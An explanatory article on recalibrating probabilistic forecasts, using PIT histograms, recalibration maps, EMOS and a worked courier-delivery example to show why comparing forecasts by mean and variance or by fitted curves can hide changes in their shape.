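# Comparing a probabilistic forecast before and after recalibration: why the whole distribution has to be measured

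## What is a probabilistic forecast, and what does recalibrating it change?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for every value that an unknown number might take, whereas an ordinary forecast gives one value. Weather services issue probabilistic forecasts for temperature and wind, central banks for inflation, and epidemiologists for the course of an influenza season. Many of these forecasts have systematic errors, such as ranges that are too narrow or outcomes that keep falling on the same side of the forecast. Recalibration corrects such errors by comparing the forecaster's past probabilities with the observed frequencies and adjusting the next forecast to match.

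Finding out what recalibration achieved means comparing the distribution first issued (the baseline forecast) with the corrected one (the recalibrated forecast). Comparing only their means and variances, a common shortcut, can miss a great deal because recalibration usually changes a distribution's shape as well as its centre and width.

### The parts of a probabilistic forecast

Suppose a courier firm forecasts the time of one delivery with a normal distribution (a bell curve) that has a mean of 10 days and a standard deviation of 1 day. This full set of probabilities for the possible delivery times is the *predictive distribution*. It gives a 68% chance of arrival between day 9 and day 11.

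The *cumulative distribution function* (CDF), written F(x), is the probability that the outcome is at most x. Here F(11) = 0.84, so the parcel has an 84% chance of arriving by day 11. The *quantile function* converts a probability back to a value. The firm's 90% quantile is 11.28 days, because the forecast gives the parcel a 90% chance of arriving by then.

Some forecasts start as a finite set of simulated outcomes, called an *ensemble*, instead of a curve. Weather centres, for example, produce ensembles by running a numerical model many times from slightly different starting conditions. An ensemble also has a CDF, which rises in steps. If five simulated deliveries take 9.2, 9.6, 10.1, 10.4 and 11.5 days, three of the five are at or below 10.2, so F(10.2) = 0.6.

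Once the parcel arrives, the firm can compute the *PIT value* (for probability integral transform), which is the forecast CDF evaluated at the outcome. If the parcel arrives after 9.5 days, the PIT value is F(9.5) = 0.31, so the delivery time is at the 31st percentile of the forecast. PIT values have no units, so the firm can pool values from two-day local deliveries with those from forty-day sea shipments.

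*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and checking it requires many cases. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) defines forecasts as calibrated if, for every probability p, the share of outcomes at or below the forecast's p-quantile approaches p as the number of cases grows. For example, about 90 out of 100 deliveries should arrive by their 90% quantiles. An outcome lies at or below the p-quantile exactly when its PIT value is at most p, so this definition is equivalent to PIT values being spread evenly between 0 and 1.

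*Sharpness* is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. The courier's central 50% interval is 1.35 days wide, and a narrower one would be sharper. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated. One of their simulations shows why calibration is not enough. Each outcome came from a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean changed from case to case. One forecaster knew the mean every time and issued that distribution. Another ignored the mean and always issued the long-run distribution, with variance 2. Both produced evenly spread PIT values, but the first forecaster's central 50% intervals were 1.35 units wide and the second's were 1.91. An even spread therefore does not prove that the individual forecasts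 are good.

### Reading a PIT histogram

The usual way to inspect a record of PIT values is to plot a histogram. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bars generally adequate. With ten bars, each should contain about 10% of the outcomes if the forecaster is calibrated.

An overconfident forecaster issues distributions that are too narrow, so outcomes land in the tails too often and the PIT histogram is U-shaped. An underconfident forecaster issues distributions that are too wide, and the histogram has a hump in the middle. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) demonstrates both with a simulated outcome equal to a quantity the forecaster knows plus standard normal noise. The forecaster centres the distribution correctly but states a standard deviation of 3/4, 1 or 5/4. Over 10,000 cases, the histograms are U-shaped, flat and hump-shaped respectively. By the normal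 CDF, the lowest of ten bars should hold 16.8% of outcomes when the stated standard deviation is 3/4, and only 5.5% when it is 5/4. Gneiting and Ranjan also reduce the diagnosis to one number, the variance of the PIT values, which is 1/12 when they are uniform, higher when the forecasts are too narrow and lower when they are too wide.

Bias tilts the histogram. If the courier's forecasts have the right spread but are half a day too early, parcels tend to arrive in the upper part of their distributions. About 22% of the PIT values then fall in the top bar and 4% in the bottom one.

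For an ensemble, forecasters plot the rank of the outcome among the simulated values and read the picture in the same way.

Real histograms can have more complicated shapes than these. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) allows for PIT distributions with several peaks and gives the formula that determines the shape in every case. If f is the forecast density and g the true one, the density of the PIT values at u is g/f, evaluated at the u-quantile of the forecast. A bar stands above the 10% line where the forecast gave too little probability and below it where the forecast gave too much, so the histogram shows how to correct the forecast.

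### Recalibration step by step

The procedure has three steps.

1. Take a set of past forecasts with known outcomes, and evaluate each forecast CDF at its outcome. This gives the PIT values u₁, …, uₙ.
2. Estimate the CDF of these PIT values. Call it R, the *recalibration map*. R(p) is the share of past outcomes that fell at or below the forecast's p-quantile.
3. When a new forecast arrives with CDF F, issue R(F(x)) in its place.

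In an example from Kuleshov and colleagues, only 80 of 100 past outcomes fell below the forecast's 95% quantile. Then R(0.95) = 0.80, so the old forecast's 95% quantile becomes the new forecast's 80% quantile. The map R adjusts every other probability between 0 and 1 in the same way.

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) explain why recalibration works in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*. The PIT value of the recalibrated forecast is R(F(Y)), where Y is the outcome and R is the CDF of F(Y). The probability that R(F(Y)) is at most α equals the probability that F(Y) is at most R⁻¹(α). That probability is R(R⁻¹(α)) = α, so the new PIT values are uniform.

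By the chain rule, the recalibrated forecast R(F(x)) has density r(F(x)) · f(x), where f is the original density and r, the derivative of R, is the PIT density. Recalibration therefore multiplies the original density at each point by the height of the (smoothed) PIT histogram at the matching percentile. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2021) gives the example of a forecast that is normal with variance 2 when the truth is normal with variance 1. The PIT density is then hump-shaped, and multiplying the forecast density by it gives exactly the true density. This raises the forecast density by 41% at the centre, where the PIT density is √2, and trims the tails, where it is close to zero.

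Recalibration assumes that the forecaster will keep making the same mistakes, but influenza forecasters often do not. Rumack and colleagues describe models that react too slowly, so their PIT values are too high while an epidemic grows and too low after it peaks. Pooling the whole season would partly cancel these opposite errors. They therefore build a separate R for each week of the season from nearby weeks in other years. For week 6, they would use weeks 3 to 9. Pooling can also hide errors among the highest outcomes. In *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, Shahroudi and Kull (2026) show an overall histogram that is flat despite such errors.

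### Three ways to estimate the map

Nobody has the true R, so the forecaster must estimate it from a finite record.

The simplest estimate is the *empirical CDF*, which sets R(p) to the fraction of past PIT values at or below p. It assumes nothing about the form of the miscalibration, and with plenty of data it converges to the true R. But it is a step function, which has no density, so forecasters who need a density smooth the steps. Rumack and colleagues fit a smooth increasing curve through them, while Dheur and Ben Taieb try both straight lines between the points and a kernel method that replaces each step with a smooth S-shaped rise.

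Kuleshov and colleagues recommend *isotonic regression*, which fits the increasing function that comes closest to a set of points. They pair each past PIT value with the fraction of PIT values at or below it, and fit the function to those pairs. Here the method is nearly the same as using the empirical CDF, because the pairs already increase and the regression doesn't smooth them. Utpala and Rai (2020), in *Quantile Regularization*, point out that the fitted function then passes through every point, which they count as overfitting, and that joining the points gives a CDF made of straight segments, so its density jumps. Dheur and Ben Taieb treat the empirical CDF as an equivalent and simpler method.

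With a *fitted beta curve*, by contrast, R has only two adjustable numbers, a and b. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) · (1−p)^(b−1). When a = b = 1, R leaves the forecast unchanged. Equal values below 1 give a U-shaped density, which widens an overconfident forecast, and equal values above 1 give a hump, which narrows an underconfident one. Unequal values correct a bias and can also make a symmetric forecast lopsided. Gneiting and Ranjan developed the beta transform for combinations of several forecasts, but it also works on a single one. The forecaster chooses the a and b that make the past PIT values most probable.

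The choice between the smoothed empirical map and the beta map depends mostly on how long the record is. Rumack and colleagues find that the beta curve is more resilient when data are scarce but can be far from the true PIT density in the tails, because the beta density goes to zero or infinity at the ends of the scale unless a or b equals 1. A beta curve also cannot follow a histogram with several peaks. Wu and Griffin show that a map which fits the PIT distribution badly enough leaves the forecast with a worse expected logarithmic score (the log of the density the forecast gave to the outcome) than no correction. Rumack and colleagues hedge against this by averaging three versions of the forecast, one with the smoothed empirical map, one with the beta map and one left alone, with weights chosen on past performance.

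Whichever estimator is used, Kuleshov and colleagues advise fitting R on cases that were not used to train the forecasting model. A model tends to perform better on its training data than on new cases, so an R fitted to the training data would correct too little.

### EMOS, which fixes the shape in advance

Weather forecasters often use another kind of post-processing (statistical correction after the model has run), *ensemble model output statistics*, or EMOS. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, proposed it for ensembles that were biased and usually too narrow. EMOS discards the ensemble's steps and puts a normal curve in their place. For ensemble members X₁, …, Xₘ with variance S², the curve has

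mean = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ, variance = c + dS².

The mean is a weighted average of the members with the bias removed. The variance increases as the members disagree more, so an uncertain day still gets a wider forecast. The forecaster chooses the coefficients that would have given the best average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over a recent training period. The CRPS measures the gap between a forecast CDF and the outcome.

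One of their cases is a 48-hour forecast of air pressure at Hope Airport in British Columbia. The five ensemble members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8 millibars. If the outcome is equally likely to take any of the six ranks among five members, it falls inside their range four times in six, so the range is nominally a two-thirds interval. The two-thirds interval from EMOS was 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars, about a third as wide, and the observed pressure had a PIT value of 0.28. Ensembles are more often too narrow than too wide, but EMOS gave the shorter interval in about 28% of the pressure forecasts.

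The method is still in wide use. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, applies it to 50-member ensembles from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and notes that both the centre's physics-based system and its newer AI system often have systematic errors that need correcting. With 50 interchangeable members the formulas become simpler:

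mean = a + b² × ensemble mean, standard deviation = c² + d² × S.

Wind speed cannot be negative and its distribution has a long upper tail, so forecasters replace the normal curve with another distribution, such as a normal curve cut off at zero or a log-normal.

A recalibration map transforms the distribution it receives, so the shape of the result depends on the baseline forecast and on the record of past forecasts and outcomes. In ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), the modeler chooses the shape in advance, and the data determine only its position and width. EMOS with a normal distribution therefore turns an ensemble with two separate clusters of outcomes into a single bell curve.

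### The delivery example

The courier firm now forecasts many deliveries. Its forecast for delivery i is a normal distribution with mean mᵢ and a standard deviation of 1 day, so only the mean varies between deliveries.

The actual errors are not normal. Parcels are seldom very early, since nothing can beat the fastest route, but a missed connection or a customs check can make one very late. Let the error, arrival time minus mᵢ, follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, shifted left by 1, the same for every delivery. An exponential distribution starts at zero, where its density is highest, and decays from there. After the shift the errors begin at −1 and have a long right tail, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their CDF is

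G(e) = 1 − exp(−(e + 1)) for e ≥ −1, and 0 below that.

So the firm has the right mean and the right variance, and the wrong shape.

To find R, write Φ for the CDF of the standard normal distribution. The baseline CDF is F(x) = Φ(x − mᵢ), so a delivery with error e has PIT value Φ(e). This is at most p exactly when e is at most Φ⁻¹(p). Hence

R(p) = G(Φ⁻¹(p)) = 1 − exp(−(1 + Φ⁻¹(p))) for p ≥ 0.159, and 0 below that,

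where 0.159 is Φ(−1), the chance that the baseline gives to an arrival more than a day early. The PIT histogram matches none of the textbook shapes. With ten bars the lowest is empty, the third holds 23% of the deliveries, the ninth under 6% and the top one 10%.

The last step is to put the baseline into the map:

R(F(x)) = G(Φ⁻¹(Φ(x − mᵢ))) = G(x − mᵢ).

Φ⁻¹ and Φ cancel, and what remains is the shifted exponential distribution placed around mᵢ, which is the true distribution of the arrival time. Some values:

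| Arrival time x | Baseline F(x) | Recalibrated R(F(x)) | Factor on the density |
|---|---|---|---|
| mᵢ − 1 | 0.159 | 0.000 | 4.13 (0 just before) |
| mᵢ − 0.5 | 0.309 | 0.393 | 1.72 |
| mᵢ | 0.500 | 0.632 | 0.92 |
| mᵢ + 1 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.56 |
| mᵢ + 2 | 0.977 | 0.950 | 0.92 |
| mᵢ + 3 | 0.999 | 0.982 | 4.13 |

The last column is the PIT density. Recalibration removes all the probability of arrival more than a day early, concentrates probability just after that point, reduces it around a day late, and raises it again for much later arrivals. A normal EMOS curve matched to the mean and variance of the past errors would have left the baseline unchanged.

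This result is exact because the derivation uses the true R. The true value of R(0.5) is 0.632, and an empirical estimate from 100 past deliveries would have a standard error of about 0.05. No beta curve could reproduce this map, even with unlimited data, because a beta density is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, while the PIT density here is zero up to 0.159.

### Change and improvement

The courier can measure how much the correction changed its forecast by comparing the two curves on the day it issues the forecast, before any parcel has arrived. To find out whether the forecast improved, it has to compare both curves with what happened. We know the forecast improved in the delivery example only because the example fixes the true distribution in advance. If a second firm started with the correct skewed curve and a faulty recalibration map turned it into the bell curve, the gap between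 the curves would be just as large, but the firm's forecasts would be worse.

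## What is lost when the two forecasts are compared by mean and variance?

The courier's baseline forecast already has the right mean and the right variance, so recalibration leaves both unchanged. Anyone who compared the two forecasts by these numbers would conclude that recalibration had done nothing. The probabilities of particular delays, measured from the forecast mean mᵢ, nevertheless change:

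| | Baseline | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error (days) | 0 | 0 |
| Variance of the error | 1 | 1 |
| More than 1 day early | 0.159 | 0 |
| More than 1 day late | 0.159 | 0.135 |
| More than 2 days late | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| More than 3 days late | 0.0013 | 0.018 |

After recalibration, a delay of more than three days is almost fourteen times as likely, while a delay of more than one day is slightly less likely. In the baseline, parcels more than a day early contribute 0.40 to the variance, parcels more than a day late contribute another 0.40, and the rest contribute 0.20. Recalibration changes these contributions to 0, 0.68 and 0.32, which still add up to a variance of 1.

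Suppose the firm owes a customer €100 whenever a parcel arrives more than two days after mᵢ, and can prevent this by paying €4 for an express service. The expected penalty is €2.28 under the baseline and €4.98 under the recalibrated forecast, so the firm buys the service only if it uses the recalibrated forecast. The recalibrated forecast is the true distribution here, so a firm that uses the baseline loses an average of €0.98 per parcel by not buying the service.

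The decision depends on the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents, here 0.04. The two forecasts lead to different decisions only for firms whose ratio lies between 0.023 and 0.050. If the express service cost €2 or €6, both forecasts would lead to the same choice. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues, 2017) therefore compares forecasts of whether it will rain at every possible cost-loss ratio.

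If the forecast error, in days, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the probability of a delay of at least two days can be anywhere from 0 to 20%. The upper limit comes from Cantelli's inequality, which states that the probability of an error of at least k standard deviations on one side is at most 1/(1 + k²). An error of +2 days with probability 0.2 and −0.5 days with probability 0.8 reaches this limit. An error of +1 or −1 day with equal probability has the same mean and variance but never produces a two-day delay. The mean and variance are therefore not enough for the firm's decision, which depends on whether the probability is above 4%.

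### When the variance doubles and the forecast hardly changes

The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. Let the baseline be a standard normal distribution, and let the recalibrated forecast be a mixture of 99% of that distribution and 1% of a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The variance becomes

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99.

The variance has roughly doubled, although 99% of the forecast is unchanged. The probability of an outcome within one unit of the mean falls only from 68.3% to 67.7%, and the two CDFs never differ by more than 0.004. A reader who saw only the variance and assumed a wider normal distribution would expect that probability to fall to 52%.

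The 1% matters to anyone exposed to extreme outcomes, because the probability of exceeding +3 rises from 0.13% to 0.52%. But a general widening of the forecast could raise the variance by the same amount, so the variance alone doesn't show that the change is a small addition to the tails.

Campopiano (2022), in *The myth of the normal curve and what to do about it*, plots a more extreme case, a contaminated normal curve that is hard to tell by eye from a standard normal but has a variance of 10.9. A 10% share of the wide component gives this variance. Contamination also makes differences in means harder to detect. Campopiano cites work by the statistician Rand Wilcox on samples of 40 from two groups whose means differ by 0.8. A t-test detected the difference about 94% of the time when both groups were normal, and 25% when both were contaminated.

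An ensemble's variance also depends heavily on chance. If 50 members are drawn from the 1% mixture, there is a 61% chance that none comes from the wide component, in which case the variance is about 1. If exactly one does, the variance averages about 3. The variances of two ensembles from the same distribution can easily differ by more than many recalibrations would change them.

### Infinite variance, two peaks and dry days

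Some forecasts have no finite variance to compare. Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom is bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. If recalibration halves the width of such a forecast, the central 90% interval shrinks from ±2.92 to ±1.46, but the variance stays infinite. Simulating an ensemble from each forecast does not help much, because the sample variance, though finite, tends to keep growing as members are added. Comparing the CDFs avoids the problem. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) applies the integrated squared difference between two CDFs to all distributions with a finite mean, which includes this one.

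A two-peaked forecast has a finite variance, but its mean can be one of the less likely outcomes. In *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature*, Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2021) looked for two-peaked forecasts in five years of 50-member forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a forecast as two-peaked if its smoothed density had two peaks with at least five members each, and at least one peak was 1.18 times as high as the trough between them. By this test, about 10% of forecasts two to three weeks ahead were two-peaked on global average, and over 30% in some regions. The test also wrongly flagged about 5% of simulated single-peaked ensembles, so false positives could explain a good part of the global figure but not the regional figures.

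In some places the peaks were 15 °C apart, with the ensemble mean near the trough between them. One cause Bertossa and colleagues suggest is a storm that forms and brings warm air in only some of the simulations.

One of the artificial test distributions puts 75% of its probability in a normal curve centred at −3 and 25% in one centred at +3, both with standard deviation 1. Its mean is −1.5 and its variance is 7.75. If the values are temperatures in degrees Celsius and a crop suffers damage below −5 °C, this two-peaked forecast gives a 1.7% probability of damage, whereas a single normal curve with the same mean and variance gives 10.4%. A grower who protects the crop whenever the risk exceeds 5% would act on the single-curve forecast but not on the two-peaked one.

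Rainfall forecasts pose a different difficulty because they can put substantial probability on exactly zero. One forecast might give equal chances to no rain and to 4 mm, while another gives rainfall an exponential distribution with mean 2 mm. Both have a mean of 2 mm and a variance of 4 mm². But if rain means more than 0.2 mm, the threshold that Vogel and colleagues use, the first forecast gives a 50% chance of rain and the second gives 90%.

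Recalibration acts directly on this lump, since a map R changes the probability of a dry day from F(0) to R(F(0)). Other kinds of post-processing also change this probability. Vogel and colleagues tested two of them on rainfall forecasts for northern tropical Africa, using data from 132 rain gauges over eight monsoon seasons. The original ensemble from the European Centre gave rain too high a probability. After post-processing, the stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies and were hardly ever above 70%. On the Guinea Coast, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for rain, 0 for none) fell from 0.48 to 0.22 with the better method. A forecast based only on past rainfall records scored 0.23, so most of the gain came from removing the ensemble's errors and very little from the information it contained about the coming weather. A table of mean rainfall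 and its variance would not show how the chance of rain had changed.

### Two weather forecasts with the same mean by construction

In *A barycenter-based approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts*, Le Coz, Tantet and colleagues (2026) provide a real case in which comparing means cannot reveal any difference. They compared two ways of combining ensembles from four weather centres (European, American, Canadian and Korean), rather than studying recalibration as such. The data were 90 forecasts from seven winters, covering weekly temperature, wind speed and the height of the 500 hPa pressure level over European land. Before combining the ensembles, they adjusted each model's mean and variance using its past forecasts.

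One method pools all the members, with equal weight for each model. The other shifts and rescales each ensemble to a common centre and spread before pooling. Both produce a barycentre, or average of distributions. The first averages the probabilities at each value, while the second approximates an average based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Both averages have the same mean, so any score that uses only the ensemble mean is the same for both.

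Suppose one model forecasts 8 °C and another 12 °C, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. Pooling gives a forecast with two peaks, at 8 and 12, a mean of 10 and a variance of 5. The Wasserstein method gives a single peak at 10 with a variance of 1. In general, the pooled variance is the average variance of the models plus the variance of their means, so disagreement between the models widens the pooled forecast. Comparing the variances would show that the two results differ, but not that one has two peaks.

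In the real forecasts, the pooled version was also wider. The extra width helped where the original ensembles were too narrow, as for temperature around the Mediterranean, and hurt where they were already too wide, as in Scandinavia.

Le Coz and colleagues scored both versions with the CRPS. For weeks three and four, the average scores did not differ significantly for any of the three variables (p = 0.36, 0.72 and 0.30). But the Wasserstein version beat a forecast made from the previous 30 years' observations significantly more often than the other version did, with p-values below 10⁻¹¹. These very small values overstate the evidence somewhat, because forecasts issued a week apart share a week of weather and so are not independent.

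A narrower forecast scores better than a wider one when its centre is nearly right and worse when its centre is far off, which could explain why the Wasserstein version won more often but not on average. Each CRPS score used the full distribution, but averaging the scores hid a difference between the forecasts.

### When the mean and variance are enough

Comparing two forecasts by mean and variance loses nothing if both belong to the same known family of distributions and the mean and variance identify each member of that family. The normal family meets this condition, so when EMOS turns one normal forecast into another, their means and variances determine every probability in both.

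A recalibration map seldom keeps a forecast in its family. If the baseline is normal, the recalibrated forecast is normal only if the map has the form

R(p) = Φ(α + βΦ⁻¹(p)), with β > 0,

where α shifts the forecast and β changes its width. Correcting a normal forecast whose variance is 2 when the true variance is 1 requires α = 0 and β = √2. None of the beta curves used for recalibration has this form, except the one that leaves the forecast unchanged. A forecaster who applies a beta map to a normal baseline therefore always changes its shape, if only slightly.

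Means and variances are also enough when the cost of a decision depends only on them. Suppose the courier books a van for time a and pays a cost equal to the squared error, (x − a)², if the parcel arrives at x. The expected cost is

variance + (mean − a)²,

so the best booking is at the mean and its expected cost is the variance. Both delivery forecasts lead to the same booking and the same cost of 1. If the cost is simply proportional to the time in transit, the mean alone is enough.

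This no longer holds if the cost rule changes slightly. If the firm pays €1 for each day of error in either direction, the best time is the forecast's median, which is mᵢ for the baseline and 0.31 days earlier for the recalibrated forecast.

### The demand for a measure of the whole distribution

Forecast users differ in their costs, and whoever compares two forecasts rarely knows all of them. This favours a measure that responds to any difference between the distributions. In 2008 Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg, in *Validation of imprecise probability models*, made the same demand for engineering models, where the task is to compare a predicted distribution with observed data. They ask that the measure:

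- reflect the full distributions, and not only their means or their means and variances;
- reduce to the ordinary difference when both distributions are single values;
- have the same units as the quantity forecast, so that an engineer can interpret it;
- have no upper limit, so that a worse mismatch can always give a larger number;
- require no choices by the analyst, so that everyone gets the same result;
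- be mathematically well behaved.

They propose the area between the two CDFs as the measure. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues adopt most of this list for climate models and turn the last item into a precise condition, which the area measure does not always meet.

Adding more moments to the mean and variance can reveal some of the changes those two miss, but not all. Skewness, which measures lopsidedness, would reveal the change in the delivery example, where it rises from 0 to 2. But higher moments depend even more on rare extreme values than the variance does, and they may not exist for heavy-tailed forecasts. Even a complete list of moments does not always identify a distribution, since other distributions share every moment of the log-normal.

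A measure that responds to every difference between the two forecasts does not show how they differ. Ferson and colleagues concede that their area is a "crude scalar summary". The courier would still want to know whether recalibration had shifted the forecast, widened it or lengthened its late tail, so the means, the variances and a few important probabilities are worth reporting alongside the distance.

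## When does fitting a standard curve first hide a difference?

To compare two forecasts, analysts often fit a standard curve to each, such as a normal, a skewed bell curve or an extreme-value distribution. They then compare the fitted parameters or compute a divergence between the curves (a number that is never negative and is zero when two distributions are equal). Fitting is convenient because it turns an ensemble or a handful of quantiles into a smooth density. But this comparison can only reveal differences that the chosen family of curves can express.

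Fitting a standard curve first is common in economics. *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions* (Mitchell, Poon and Zhu, 2024) describes how economists forecast the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles of GDP growth and then fit the skewed-t distribution whose quantiles come closest. The skewed-t is a bell curve with four parameters, for location, scale, lopsidedness and tail weight. The International Monetary Fund has adopted the method, and *FARS* (2025), a package for the statistical software R, automates it. A forecast with one peak and a forecast with two can have the same four quantiles, in which case both get the same fitted curve.

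### Fitted normals and the Dawid–Sebastiani score

Fitting a normal curve by matching the mean and variance discards everything else about the forecast. Comparing two such fits therefore compares only the forecasts' means and variances, whichever divergence the analyst uses.

The *Dawid–Sebastiani score* makes the same reduction when it compares a forecast with an outcome. For a forecast F with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an outcome y, it is

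DSS(F, y) = 2 log σ + (y − μ)²/σ²,

and lower is better. If the outcomes have mean m and variance s², the expected score is 2 log σ + (s² + (m − μ)²)/σ², which is lowest when μ = m and σ = s. A forecaster who knows the true distribution therefore cannot do better than to report it, so the score is proper. It is not strictly proper, because every other forecast with the correct mean and variance does equally well, as Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, point out. If all the candidate forecasts are normal, there are no such ties and the score is strictly proper.

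The courier's two forecasts share their mean and standard deviation, so both score (y − mᵢ)² on every delivery. Both score 9 on a parcel that is three days late, although such a delay is far more likely under the recalibrated forecast.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues give the divergence that belongs to this score. Between a forecast F and a distribution G it is

σ_G²/σ_F² − log(σ_G²/σ_F²) + (μ_F − μ_G)²/σ_F² − 1.

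This is zero whenever the means and variances agree. It is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal curves with those means and variances.

### The Kullback–Leibler divergence, with and without the fit

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from a recalibrated forecast with density g to a baseline with density f is

KL(g, f) = ∫ g(x) log(g(x)/f(x)) dx.

The divergence is the average amount by which the recalibrated forecast would beat the baseline on the logarithmic score if outcomes followed g. In the delivery example, the average log density is −1 under the recalibrated forecast and −1.42 under the baseline, so the divergence is 0.42 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This means the recalibrated forecast gives the actual arrival time about 1.5 times as much density, on a geometric average. Fitting a normal curve to each forecast first makes the divergence 0, because the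 two fitted curves are the same.

The divergence in the other direction, from the baseline to the recalibrated forecast, is infinite because the baseline gives some probability to arrivals more than a day early and the recalibrated forecast gives them none. It would still be infinite if the baseline gave them only a one-in-a-million chance.

When the baseline is normal, it is possible to work out exactly how much the fit hides. The average log density of a normal curve depends only on the mean and variance of the outcomes, so the full divergence splits into two parts:

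KL(recalibrated, baseline) = KL(fitted normal, baseline) + KL(recalibrated, fitted normal).

The last term disappears when the analyst fits a normal curve to the recalibrated forecast. For the courier, that term accounts for the entire 0.42.

Using the actual densities has a drawback of its own. Because recalibration multiplies the baseline density by the PIT density r, substituting p = F(x) reduces the divergence to

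∫ r(p) log r(p) dp.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a recalibrated forecast to its baseline measures only how far the PIT histogram is from flat, whatever the baseline is. If the courier's forecasts were ten times as wide and its errors ten times as large, the divergence would still be 0.42 nats, although the correction would move the predicted arrival times by days instead of hours.

### Why ensembles need a fit or a bin width

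The logarithmic score can't be computed directly from an ensemble, because an ensemble has no density. Pic and colleagues name this as a limit of the score. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) makes the same point about forecasts of several quantities at once, and adds that the result then depends heavily on how the analyst approximates the density.

The five simulated deliveries from the start, at 9.2, 9.6, 10.1, 10.4 and 11.5 days, show how much the divergence can depend on how the values are grouped. Suppose a correction adds 0.1 days to each. If each distinct value is treated separately, the original and corrected ensembles share no values and the divergence is infinite. If the analyst counts members in one-day bins starting at day 9, both ensembles have counts of 2, 2 and 1, and the divergence is 0. With half-day bins, the member at 10.4 moves into a bin that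 was empty in the original ensemble, so the divergence from the corrected ensemble to the original is infinite again.

One exception is a recalibration map applied directly to the ensemble's step-shaped CDF. It changes the members' weights but not their values, so the divergence from the new weights to the old is finite. This divergence does not depend on how far apart the members are.

### What a beta map does to a normal forecast

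How much of the difference a fitted curve hides depends on the recalibration map. Rêgo, Cintra and Cordeiro (2022), in *On Some Properties of the Beta Normal Distribution*, study the distribution produced by recalibrating a normal forecast using a beta map with parameters a and b.

Take a standard normal baseline and the map with a = 1 and b = 2. The PIT density is 2(1 − p), so the recalibrated density is

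2(1 − Φ(x)) · φ(x),

where φ is the standard normal density. This is the distribution of the smaller of two independent normal draws, a case of the general rule for whole-number parameters in *Weibull-Normal Distribution and its Applications*. It is also a skew-normal distribution, with mean −0.56, variance 0.68 and a skewness of only about −0.14.

Fitting a normal curve loses very little here. The divergence from the recalibrated forecast to the baseline is 0.193 nats, and the fitted normal accounts for 0.192 of it. The probability of an outcome below −2 is 4.5% under the recalibrated forecast and 4.1% under the fit. The fit gets worse further out, where the probability of an outcome below −3 is 0.27% under the recalibrated forecast and 0.16% under the fit.

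In the same example, recalibration lowered the mean by 0.56 and the variance by almost a third. But when the recalibrated forecast is written as a skew-normal, it has location 0 and scale 1, just like the baseline, and only the shape parameter changes, from 0 to −1. An analyst reading the parameters one by one could easily conclude that the centre and width had not changed.

The size of a change in a parameter does not show how much the forecast changed. In a Student t distribution, the degrees of freedom determine how heavy the tails are. Raising them from 2 to 3 lowers the 95% quantile from 2.92 to 2.35, while raising them from 30 to 300 lowers it only from 1.70 to 1.65.

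With other parameters, a beta map can give a normal forecast two peaks, which no fitted normal would reveal. Famoye, Lee and Eugene (2004) reported this in *Beta-Normal Distribution*, and Rêgo and colleagues worked out exactly when it happens. When a = b, there are two peaks if both parameters are below 1 − π/4, or about 0.215. A map with these parameters corresponds to a severely overconfident record, in which about a third of outcomes fell in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution and another third in the highest tenth. If the truth is normal and three times as wide as the forecast, for example, the best-fitting beta map has a = b ≈ 0.17, and recalibration produces two peaks where the truth has one. Normal curves fitted before and after recalibration would show that the forecast had widened but would miss the false peaks.

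Some recalibration maps keep a forecast in its original family. The map with a = 1 and b = 2 turns an exponential forecast with mean 2 into one with mean 1, and any map of the form R(p) = pᵃ keeps an extreme-value distribution within its family. In these cases, comparing fitted curves from that family loses no information.

### When the fitted curve can have only one peak

A more flexible curve than the normal, such as the skewed-t, helps with lopsided forecasts but not with every shape. Mitchell and colleagues drew samples from five known distributions and tried to recover each distribution from its estimated quantiles. One was a mixture of two narrow normal curves, with a third of the probability around 0 and two thirds around 1. The skewed-t fit got the mean and variance almost exactly right, with mean squared errors that round to 0.00, but its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true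 distribution was 0.30 with 100 observations and 0.31 with 1,000. More data could not help, because no skewed-t has two peaks. Joining 19 estimated quantiles with straight lines, and adding normal tails at the ends, reduced the divergence to 0.03 with 100 observations and 0.00 with 1,000.

Both methods did about equally well when the true distribution was normal. Although the skewed-t fit is simple, it sometimes produced a forecast with infinite variance when fitted to 100 observations from a skewed, single-peaked distribution.

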